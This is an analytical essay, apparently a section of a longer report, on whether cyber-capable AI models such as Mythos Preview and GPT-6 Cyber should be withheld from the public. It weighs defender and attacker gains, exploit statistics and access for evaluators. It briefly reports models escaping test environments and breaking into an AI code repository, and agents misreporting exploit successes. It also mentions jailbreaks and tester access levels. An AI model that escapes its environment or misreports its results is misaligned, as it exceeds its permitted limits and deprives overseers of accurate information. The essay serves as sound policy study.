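Curl's experience suggests that maintainers may need something other than the strongest model. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), countless people responded to Mythos Preview's one minor finding in curl by pointing out how carefully programmers had already checked the code. That may partly explain why it found so little, but other tools found more. Axios reports that in a batch of 18 curl vulnerabilities, Aisle's system found six and Mythos Preview found one. Aisle combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further. The comparison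 shows that keeping Mythos from the public did not stop others from finding flaws, but it does not show which system is better, because the two may not have searched for equally long.

In November curl tried another kind of help. Anthropic offers a service called OSS Scanner, which runs a model on Anthropic's own machines and sends the maintainers what it finds, so they need no access to the model. It reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

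| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a suggested change that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

Of the service's 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix. But most fixes still took human effort, and 11 of the bugs were unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, at most five of which could have come from the scanner. Curl, at least, was short of people with time to read reports and write patches, and giving the public a better tool for producing reports would not fix that. Less carefully checked projects might get more from a scan, though they may also have fewer people to deal with the results.

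### Small firms, hospitals and schools

Small organisations vary in what they could do with such a model. The company from the first section that sells appointment software to clinics might have only ten employees, yet the one missing check in its software exposes every patient's letters. It writes its own code, so it can repair any flaw a model finds. By Anthropic's reasoning it should have access, but it is far too small to meet a test based on harm to 100 million people. Most small firms, however, buy their software and can only install the maker's updates.

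Attacks on small firms are common, but most do not involve the kind of flaw these models find. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, cited by Axios, at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of those. A model that finds flaws might have made little difference in the rest. Morgan Adamski, who advises companies on security at PwC, told Axios that firms should concentrate on fundamentals such as controlling access to data, managing accounts and keeping up with known vulnerabilities.

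Baloo draws the opposite conclusion about organisations with few staff. She argues that AI can make up for missing skills, so restricting it widens the gap between those who can defend themselves and those who can't. A hospital with two technicians probably doesn't employ anyone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, as a bank may, so it has more to gain from a model that can do some of that work.

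Suppose a hospital owns an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches. The hospital cannot repair the scanner's flaws, so a list of them would not help much. But a model that could attack a copy of the hospital's network might find that anyone on the visitors' Wi-Fi can reach the scanner. Technicians could close that route in an afternoon. Finding it requires the ability to plan and carry out an attack, the ability developers are most reluctant to release.

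Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says Glasswing left out schools, hospitals and utilities, which often cannot afford modern defences or replace old systems. Anthropic expanded Glasswing into healthcare, power and water in June, but 150 new members could hardly include every local hospital and water company. Some of these organisations would also struggle to use the model even if they were given access. Axios reports that small and medium-sized firms cannot consistently use the most advanced American models, partly because of high running costs. Someone would also have to supervise any test, since a model that attacked a hospital's live network by mistake could disable equipment that patients depend on. Many small organisations would probably do better to hire a security firm that has access than to run the model themselves.

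### What else the public loses

Even if ordinary users don't need exploits, they may want the model's other abilities. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic acknowledged that models of its class would bring "myriad other benefits" besides security. Withholding it from the public because it could exploit software flaws also denied those benefits to people such as novelists, accountants and chemists.

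Claims made at Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest how large these benefits could be. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's scientists said that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their drug-design work about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These claims come from a customer and the seller, and laboratory work has yet to show whether any candidate will become a drug. Users also had other good models in the meantime, so they lost only the new model's advantage over those.

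Still, the argument that ordinary users don't need a model that can hack can justify blocking that ability, but it cannot by itself justify withholding the whole model from someone who wants help with a novel. The large organisations in Glasswing did not get the model's other benefits either, because they had agreed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Nobody outside Anthropic had those benefits until June.

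Fable 5 at least partly separated general usefulness from the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said Fable 5 worked as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no safeguard triggered. Biologists and chemists benefited less, because most of their requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

### Protection through other people's patches

Defenders of restricted release can reply that small users don't need the model because they benefit when others use it. If a browser company repairs a flaw and sends out an automatic update, a pensioner with an old laptop gets the same protection as a bank. Repairs to open-source code can reach even more users. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) announces that Oxide, a computer maker that publishes all the code it writes, joined Glasswing in July to scan that code with Mythos 5. Anybody who uses Oxide's code can take the fixes.

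This works well for phones, browsers and online services, which cover most of what private users have. If the appointment-software company runs its program on its own servers, one fix protects every clinic, but if each clinic runs its own copy, slow installation is again a problem. Just Security puts the usual delay between a patch and its installation at weeks to months. That delay was less dangerous when attackers exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. A model that builds exploits in hours increases the danger.

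Steve Blank, who writes about technology and defence, thinks little of the protection will reach small organisations. In *Anthropic Mythos*, he lists county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts among those whose systems will stay unpatched for years, and writes that security work at the top "does not trickle down". His claim is too strong for a school whose pupils work on laptops that update themselves, but much more plausible for a water utility with old control software that nobody has time to patch. Such organisations could move to cloud services that a large firm maintains, but they would then depend on that firm.

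Vendors' patches also can't fix mistakes that their customers make. A hospital may have connected its scanner to the wrong network, or a school's technician may have written a small program for storing grades and left out the password check. Vendors won't find these problems by checking their own code, so someone has to test the hospital's network and the school's program directly, and that person needs access to a suitable tool.

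## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

If a developer offers a model to everyone, a hospital that wants to test its own network gets it on the same day as the criminals who want to break in. Besides showing that many defenders need the model, supporters of wide access therefore have to show that defenders would gain more from it than attackers would, or that attackers would soon have something as good anyway.

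### Why defenders might gain more

Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, thinks defenders have several advantages. They far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can use a model to look for flaws before releasing it. If the company that makes the clinics' appointment software did this with every new version, it could catch a missing check before any attacker could exploit it.

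The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, gives the example of a bank and an attacker with the same model. The bank can scan its own source code, while the attacker has to probe from the outside. The bank can also remove a flaw permanently, after which the attacker can no longer use it.

This works well for code the bank wrote and keeps private. But banks also run open-source programs, which the attacker can read just as easily, and programs from vendors that don't let customers see or change the code. For both kinds of program, whoever maintains the code has the advantage, and the bank is in much the same position as the clinics.

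Defenders also lose more than attackers from a model's refusals. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can train the refusals away, while a security team with a company account has to accept them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes an extreme example, an OpenAI test of building remote attacks in which GPT-6 Astra refused every task, even in the less restricted version for approved defenders. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI gives only to selected customers, completed 95% of the tasks.

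Baloo of Aisle told Help Net Security that policymakers should ask whether a tool helps defenders more than attackers overall, instead of asking whether it could help an attacker, which is true of a lot of security technology. She compares this weighing of benefits to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. But officials in that process are judging a known flaw, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has to guess at thousands that nobody has found yet.

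Several of these speakers have something to gain. Aisle builds its product partly on other companies' models, so Baloo has a business reason to want them widely available. OpenAI has complained that a government access process keeps the best tools from defenders, and it sells those tools. R Street generally prefers markets to regulation. Anthropic, too, has commercial reasons to favour its own restricted programme. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement.

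### What attackers have in their favour

Attackers have an advantage because they can stop searching once they have found enough flaws for an attack, while defenders have to keep searching for as long as any may be left. Even a defender who fixes 99 out of 100 flaws leaves one for an attacker to use. This example exaggerates the advantage a little, since most serious attacks have to get past several defences. Mythos Preview usually needed two to four flaws to take over a Linux machine.

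Flaws are also hard to repair. The Hacker News (2026) cites research in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed to patch a flaw fully or introduced a new one. A patch has to stop every version of an attack without breaking the program for anyone, while an exploit only has to work on the attacker's target. Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw. According to The Hacker News, attackers already use AI to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws, which leaves users less time to update.

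Baloo and Saxe both think defenders were losing before these models arrived, and conclude that defenders should get them. Saxe expects people who are losing to adopt AI quickly. Baloo says defenders are short of time, staff and tools, while attackers rarely have to worry about budgets or purchasing rules. Her description is probably right, and it makes Saxe's prediction less likely. However motivated it is, a hospital that takes nine months to approve a new tool will be slower than a criminal who can start using it immediately. Baloo thinks momentum currently favours attackers, though she expects defenders to have gained more five years from now.

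### GPT-6 Cyber and Linux

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. OpenAI announced the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the procedure.

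One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of its more than 40 million lines. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Finally, agents used the most promising flaws to attack machines with the standard protections of a common Linux distribution, and built 1,169 working exploits. Many of these shared a flaw with another exploit, so OpenAI grouped them into 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The system also wrote a patch for each vulnerability.

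The 948 exploited flaws are 55% of the 1,724 that the model reproduced, but this isn't quite a success rate, because the agents tried only the most promising flaws and OpenAI merged duplicates after the exploits were finished. The agents' reports also weren't always reliable. In an earlier run they claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of those had taken control through a different, unknown flaw from the intended one. OpenAI then added an independent check. The mistake is worrying because it suggests that the kernel had so many flaws that agents trying to use one could find another by accident.

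Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* notes that all 948 exploits require an attacker who can already run code on the machine as an ordinary user. OpenAI designed, ran and scored the test itself, and announced the model the next day. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* said the report read like guerrilla marketing but that nobody should ignore the results. Linux maintainers can check each flaw OpenAI reports to them, which makes this claim easier to test than most.

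Not all of the flaws were new. OpenAI said that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, so somebody already knew about the other 360. Ten days after the start of the run, when OpenAI had finished its scan and manual analysis, the flaws stood as follows:

| State after ten days | Flaws | Share of the 948 |
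|---|---|---|
| Patched in the main version of the kernel | 61 | 6% |
| Patch written and waiting in staging | 43 | 5% |
| Reported and under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
| None of these | 545 | 57% |

The first three rows add up to 403, not 360. OpenAI may have counted at different times or used a stricter definition of "known". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats a claim that the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported, which doesn't fit these figures. By 5 November, OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working through the rest.

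The 299 flaws in the third row matter most for the comparison between attackers and defenders, because anyone could read about them but users had no finished patch to install. They also suggest that other people were finding many of the same flaws at about the same time. If so, a defender can't count on a flaw staying secret just because the model that found it is restricted. The people discussing these flaws in public were presumably trying to get them fixed, whereas an attacker who found one would have kept quiet.

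The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. A wealthy company can afford a run like this to search an important program thoroughly and give the results to everyone. An attacker with the same model could spend much less, because he would need only one of the 948 flaws.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but weaker evidence that they need wide access. The model's developer did the searching, and the maintainers received reports and patches without running the model. This arrangement works for Linux because billions of people depend on it. OpenAI is unlikely to spend $1.2 million searching a program used by forty clinics, so the company that makes the program would have to run the model itself.

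### Firefox

Firefox is a harder test of whether defenders can get ahead of attackers, because it had already been through several rounds of AI testing. In April, Mozilla released a version that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber then found another 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

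Mozilla fixed these flaws quickly. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* notes that Mozilla's security bulletin for Firefox 159, published on 27 October, credits OpenAI's researchers with finding several of the flaws fixed in that version. According to Hardwareluxx, Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings by the time OpenAI announced the model on 5 November. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says that Mozilla has fixed all 81, but the other reports say only that some or many were fixed.

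The speed of the fixes is the most encouraging part for defenders. Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself on most computers, so users may have had the fixes before they heard about the flaws. But there were still 81 flaws left to find, which is less encouraging. A head start with one model covers only the flaws that model can find, so a defender who has fixed them all may have to start again when a stronger model appears.

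### Has AI led to more successful attacks?

Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers haven't become more successful as models have improved. If he is right, that is evidence against the view that wide access mainly helps attackers. In his experience, professionals hired by companies to attack their systems nearly always get in. He infers that attackers could already break into most networks without AI, so more zero-days wouldn't help them much. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, he thinks there would have been a visible flood of break-ins by now. He accepts that many break-ins go unnoticed, but doubts that attackers could do much on a network without occasionally being caught.

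In July, Saxe added that AI was mostly improving attackers' existing methods, such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. Saxe cited threat reports from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

If, as Saxe argues, attackers don't need zero-days, finding and fixing them won't stop many attacks. His list of what lets attackers into most networks includes exposed administrator pages, missing two-step logins, out-of-date software and accounts with too many permissions. Defenders can work on all of these with an ordinary public model. His argument therefore weakens both the case for restricting a model like Mythos and his own side's claim that defenders are in trouble without one.

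His experience with hired professionals also says little about the less skilled attackers whom supporters of restriction worry about most.

The claim that there has been "no surge" is harder to defend in November than it was in July. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers reported in October that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. If both doubled, the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed about the same, but defenders had twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. These figures don't establish that AI was the cause. They also don't measure harm, since a flaw that attackers exploit may affect ten victims or ten million.

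One documented attack doesn't fit either side's argument very well. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from its test environments and broke into part of a large online repository of AI code. The attack showed that such models can get into a real company's systems, which AISI's undefended simulations could not show. But no member of the public was involved, and restricting customers' access would not have prevented it.

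### How long does a head start last?

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justifies a larger programme for approved defenders by saying it gives them a head start, the same reason Anthropic gave for Glasswing. The head start could end if somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good, another company sells a comparable model without adequate safeguards, or the restricted model leaks.

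Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI estimated in July that they were 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks. By these estimates, the head start that began when Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos fits that range. The lag estimates are averages across tests, though, and a model can match another on a benchmark without being as good at a long attack.

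Models can improve a lot in a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 Linux flaws, while GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 using the same system. TechRadar gives a figure of 24 for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. An attacker two generations behind would therefore have far fewer exploits to choose from. One may be enough, but the flaws a weaker model can exploit are probably among the easier ones, and defenders with a stronger model could try to fix those first. How well this works depends on how many of those flaws the stronger model also finds.

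Some people think attackers never had to wait for a model that could find such flaws. After Anthropic's April announcement, Aisle gave cheap open-weight models the code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to R Street, all eight models Aisle tested detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the central steps of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. R Street concludes that open models at least match Mythos at identifying certain flaws.

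That conclusion is limited because Aisle had already picked out the relevant code. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding the passage in a large program. A model that called every passage dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight, so the result means little without the models' false-alarm rate on sound code.

Suppose an attacker splits Linux's 40 million lines into 400,000 passages of 100 lines each. At about 10 tokens per line, a small model could read them all for around $44. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the sound passages, the attacker would have about 4,000 false alarms to sort through. OpenAI's system filtered out false alarms by having agents try to trigger every suspected flaw, and it then had to turn the real flaws into exploits. Aisle's test didn't measure whether models could confirm flaws this way or build exploits, and Mythos Preview's clearest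 advantage over earlier models was in building exploits.

Still, an attacker can add those steps with other tools. Sakana AI, the Japanese developer that sells Fugu, claims that the system matches Fable and Mythos by coordinating several models. Attackers who combine models in this way may be less far behind than the lag of any single open-weight model suggests.

A leak could also end the head start early. The group that got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor was using a model that Anthropic could monitor and cut off, which limited the damage the group could do. Stolen weights would have been much worse, because Anthropic could not have taken them back. Admitting more organisations gives more defenders a head start but also creates more places where the model could leak.

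### What defenders can repair in that time

How useful 4 or 7 months are depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find. As an invented example, suppose they fix the same fraction of the remaining flaws every month. If it takes *h* months to fix half of them, then after *t* months

*share fixed = 1 − (1/2)^(t/h)*

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
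|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |

Of 1,000 flaws, the fast defenders would have 250 left after four months, and the slow defenders would have 630. Another three months would reduce the slow defenders' total to about 445. If they repaired flaws as quickly as the fast defenders, they would have 250 left after the original four months. At these rates, spending money on faster repair does more good than a longer delay.

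Even a 91% repair rate may leave a program exposed. If a program starts with ten serious flaws and each independently has a 91% chance of being repaired, the chance that all ten are repaired is about 39%. At a 75% repair rate, it is about 6%. An attacker's chance of success is lower than the chance that a flaw remains, because the attacker still has to find the flaw and get past other defences.

The Linux figures give a rough estimate of a real patching rate. Maintainers patched 61 of the 948 flaws within the ten days. If they kept patching the same share of the remaining flaws every ten days, they would fix half in about 3.4 months, or in about 2 months if the 43 staged patches count as finished. So Linux is closer to the fast row than the slow one. But Linux is one of the best-maintained programs in the world, OpenAI supplied proposed patches, and ten days is a very short period for predicting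 months ahead.

It is unclear whether people can sustain this pace. After the launch of Glasswing, LWN, a news site about Linux, warned that more reports would mean more work for already overloaded maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users. It announced a programme to help open-source maintainers, in which security engineers review the model's findings before passing them on. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was more hopeful on 8 November. According to ITPro, he wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

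After a patch is added to the main version of Linux, most owners can't install it until their distributor includes it in an update. OpenAI's researchers now advise people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine can take full control of that machine.

Some patches take longer to reach all the systems that need them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to show that a critical flaw in Brotli, a tool for compressing data, could let an attacker run code in the applications that use it. Brotli's maintainers can fix their own code once, but every affected application then needs the corrected version. In another test, the industrial security company Dragos gave a model access to a mock power plant with almost no information. The model found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for the plant's protective equipment.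 Operators can't always restart equipment like this to install an update, so patching may take them longer than the slow row of the table shows.

This makes it less clear than the table suggests when the head start ends. Restricting a model helps keep undisclosed flaws from attackers, but once maintainers publish a patch, an attacker no longer has to find the flaw, only to write an exploit before the target installs the patch. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write such exploits. For a target that is slow to install patches, the head start on a particular flaw could therefore end the day the patch is published, months before attackers have a model that could have found the flaw.

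The calculation also assumes that no new flaws appear, which is wrong for any program still in development. Suppose stronger models and new code add 100 findable flaws a month. Defenders who fix half of their open flaws every two months would eventually have about 290 open at any time, and those who take six months to fix half would have about 870. A longer head start can help defenders through the first rush of discoveries, but it does not change these eventual totals, which depend on how fast defenders fix flaws.

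### Encryption and intrusion software

Baloo and Saxe both cite the "crypto wars" of the 1990s as a warning against restriction. The US government treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it, much like a weapon and limited its export. American companies therefore sold weakened versions abroad. A common export version used 40-bit keys, which were short enough for determined people with 1990s computers to try every combination. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weakened encryption. Baloo concludes that the restrictions mainly delayed defenders.

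The history is a good warning about deliberately weakened products, which can cause trouble long after the policy has ended. But encryption mostly protects data. The government feared that it could no longer read other people's messages, not that criminals would use encryption to break into hospitals. Encryption was also very hard to contain, because a competent programmer anywhere could write it from a published description. A leading AI model, by contrast, takes enormous computing power to train, and a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse access. The comparison becomes more convincing once an open-weight model is equally good, because a restriction may then again affect mainly those who obey it.

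Saxe also lists Metasploit (a collection of ready-made exploits), Kali Linux (an operating system full of security-testing tools), and fuzzing. He writes that people feared all three, and that the argument that they helped defenders won each time because it was correct. Security teams do use all three every day, but the argument's success doesn't prove it was correct, and nobody can know how many attacks Metasploit made possible over the past twenty years. Metasploit users also mostly attack flaws that somebody else has already found, whereas GPT-6 Cyber found 588 new ones in Linux and wrote the exploits itself.

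The other precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 they added tools for making and controlling "intrusion software", partly to keep surveillance products away from repressive governments. The wording was so broad that security researchers feared they would need a licence to send a foreign colleague an exploit that demonstrated a flaw. The US proposed strict rules in 2015 and withdrew them after many objected. In 2017, the member countries exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Baloo recalls having to explain that vulnerability research is a defensive discipline.

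Any rule for AI models could repeat this mistake, because a description of a dangerous task will usually cover defenders' work as well. But under Wassenaar, a researcher could have broken the law by sharing her own discovery with someone abroad, whereas a researcher without access to Mythos can still look for flaws, use other models and tell anyone what she finds. A licensing officer also has to make the right decision in advance, because an exporter loses control of software once a foreign customer has a copy. A developer that hosts its model can admit an applicant it has doubts about, monitor what he does and cut him off if necessary.

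## What is lost when only large organisations can use and test a model?

Outsiders check an AI company's claims mostly by using its products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early or special access. A developer that withholds a model from the public therefore also withholds it from most of the outsiders who would test it.

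Nature's *Too dangerous to release* (May 2026) reported that researchers without access to Mythos could hardly tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained in The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) that independent experts couldn't learn the model's strengths and weaknesses, knowledge that would help them defend against it.

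### What outsiders check

Outsiders can sometimes find a gap in a capability claim just by reading the developer's report. Anthropic published how often human experts agreed with the severity ratings in 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that the company did not publish how often the model's unfiltered output wrongly called sound code vulnerable. A small team could use the model if the 198 came from 250 raw reports, but if they came from 5,000, sorting them would take a lot of skilled work.

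Anthropic could publish Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate, but outsiders would need access to the model to confirm it. According to Schneier, independent researchers who examined similar models found that AI which detects nearly every real flaw also reports plausible flaws in code that programmers have already fixed. For Mythos Preview, outsiders had little more than its five reports on curl. Four were false alarms, but five reports are too few to estimate a rate.

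In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who accepted some of the results but couldn't tell how much humans had helped. Anthropic had described much of its procedure, so a careful reader could answer part of that complaint, but a reader without access couldn't run the same prompt on the same model to see if it worked.

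Who tests a model affects which of the failures its developer missed are found. Schneier expects models like Mythos to do best on software that resembles their training material, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software. Suppose Anthropic's staff try the model on a hospital's infusion pump, find no vulnerabilities and conclude that the danger is low. An attacker who knows the pump could explain its workings to the model and find one. Schneier wants specialists to have access so that they can find such problems first. A developer can invite experts in the fields it already worries about, but it needs public access to reach experts in fields it hasn't considered.

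Safeguards are easier to test in a public model because anyone with an account faces the same refusals and classifiers as an attacker. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon had told the White House about a jailbreak. Testers had much less to probe in Mythos Preview, because its classifiers monitored partners' requests without blocking any.

Studying a model's effects on users requires a large and varied group of users. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and encouragement of self-harm among the harms that can arise between people and AI systems. Researchers would be unlikely to learn much about these harms from security engineers who use the model to scan code. That matters little while only engineers have the model, but a developer that later offers it to everyone will have almost no evidence about them.

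| Check | With only a published report | With public access | With researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating capability claims | Can find gaps in the method or figures | Partly, because safeguards hide some abilities | Yes, if testers get the same version without safeguards |
| Finding missed failures | Rarely | Yes, but only after release | Yes, in fields the chosen researchers know |
| Testing safeguards | No | Yes, under the same conditions as an attacker | Yes, and more thoroughly if testers can examine the classifiers |
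| Studying effects on users | Only if the developer publishes usage data | Yes | Very little, because researchers are unlike the public |

### Why public access is not enough

A public release of Mythos Preview would have left some of these questions unanswered. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits may stop testers from running enough trials for a reliable result. The paper divides the access a developer can give testers into three levels.

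With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. The developer may also let them switch off the classifiers, read the model's reasoning, or use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets testers train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, testers can examine and change all of the model's internal states.

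The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it:

*1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095*

A tester with grey-box access can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If she knows which answer to look for, she can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give that whole answer, without waiting for it to appear.

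Deeper access also brings more risk. Testers could work out parts of the model's design from those probabilities, and a leaked list of the classifiers' weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting what each tester sees and recording what testers do.

Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

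Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that researchers need a model's training data, code and checkpoints to reproduce results and investigate the model's behaviour. Ai2 publishes all of these for its own models, so it is also promoting its own approach. Developers of commercial models rarely share these materials even when the model is public, so restricting Mythos took little from this kind of research.

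Outsiders may also want to use a model in their own work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post about AI safety research, warns that researchers outside the leading companies could fall far behind those inside if the best models stay internal. Public release doesn't fully solve this, because a model's safeguards can still block safety research. One researcher commented that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their group's safety work, and that Fable 5 refused a wider range of it.

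### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to jailbreak a model may break the developer's terms of use, and probing the computer systems around it can look like a crime. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to charge people for good-faith security research.

This policy leaves large gaps. It doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, it doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it. The department wrote it for people who look for security flaws, so it is unclear whether the policy would protect someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more contagious. The policy also has little to do with research on how chatbots affect lonely users.

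Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and developers create "safe harbors" to protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices. They want these protections to be narrow enough that someone is still liable if a careless tester causes harm.

Even a generous safe harbour would not help a researcher who has no access to the model. Researchers who get special access usually work under individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence when testing happens, what it covers and what testers publish. Developers also do not always promise in advance to let others repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because it had promised to publish materials and consult experts, but not to have third parties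 reproduce its results.

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to complain. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, researchers discussed whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, should reveal what special access it has. One argued for secrecy because other groups would otherwise pester the developers for the same access. Another replied that safety organisations shouldn't make the developers' arguments for them.

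### Who chooses, and who profits

Schneier thinks Anthropic tried to act responsibly, but he objects to a private company deciding alone "which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". Its staff and expertise are finite, so it will miss things. If it misses the software that runs a hospital, the patients will suffer for a choice they had no part in. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similar objection from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. He said it makes no sense for private individuals to be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

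The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Less scrupulous developers could use the same justification to control who gets access and what answers they receive, though the paper doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It also argues that restricting models diverts money and attention from repairing weak systems, and notes that the US government has proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency. This second argument is weaker, because nothing suggests that restricting Mythos caused the proposed cut, and Project Glasswing itself paid for a lot of repair work.

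The restriction also has commercial effects. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and have access to the model, while Gurvich's company couldn't use it. Anthropic stands to gain too. Mint notes that participants will eventually pay five times the price of Opus. According to *Release tension*, makers of applications such as Cursor, a programming tool that lets customers switch between AI models, can't easily support a model they can't use. Some of their customers may therefore move to the model developer's own tools.

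Mint replies that Anthropic's gain "may be a price worth paying", because rivals will eventually develop similar hacking abilities and some of them care less about safety. Anthropic also gave access to Google, a direct competitor in AI, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to keep the model from rivals.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often developers restrict access. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. But if the same partners get every new model four months early, they will always be four months ahead, even though each restriction is temporary.

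### Access outside the United States

All of Glasswing's launch partners were American, but many governments and banks in other countries also wanted the model. Nolan described who had access ten days after the announcement. The table also shows what had happened by mid-June.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Access to Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing's eleven launch partners | Announced with the project |
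| 17 April | US government departments | The White House was preparing to let them use a version |
| 17 April | British banks | Anthropic had assured the Bank of England that their access would begin the following week |
| 17 April | Regulators and executives elsewhere, particularly in Europe | Still waiting |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic announced that they would join Glasswing |
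| 12 June | All foreign nationals | US export controls applied |

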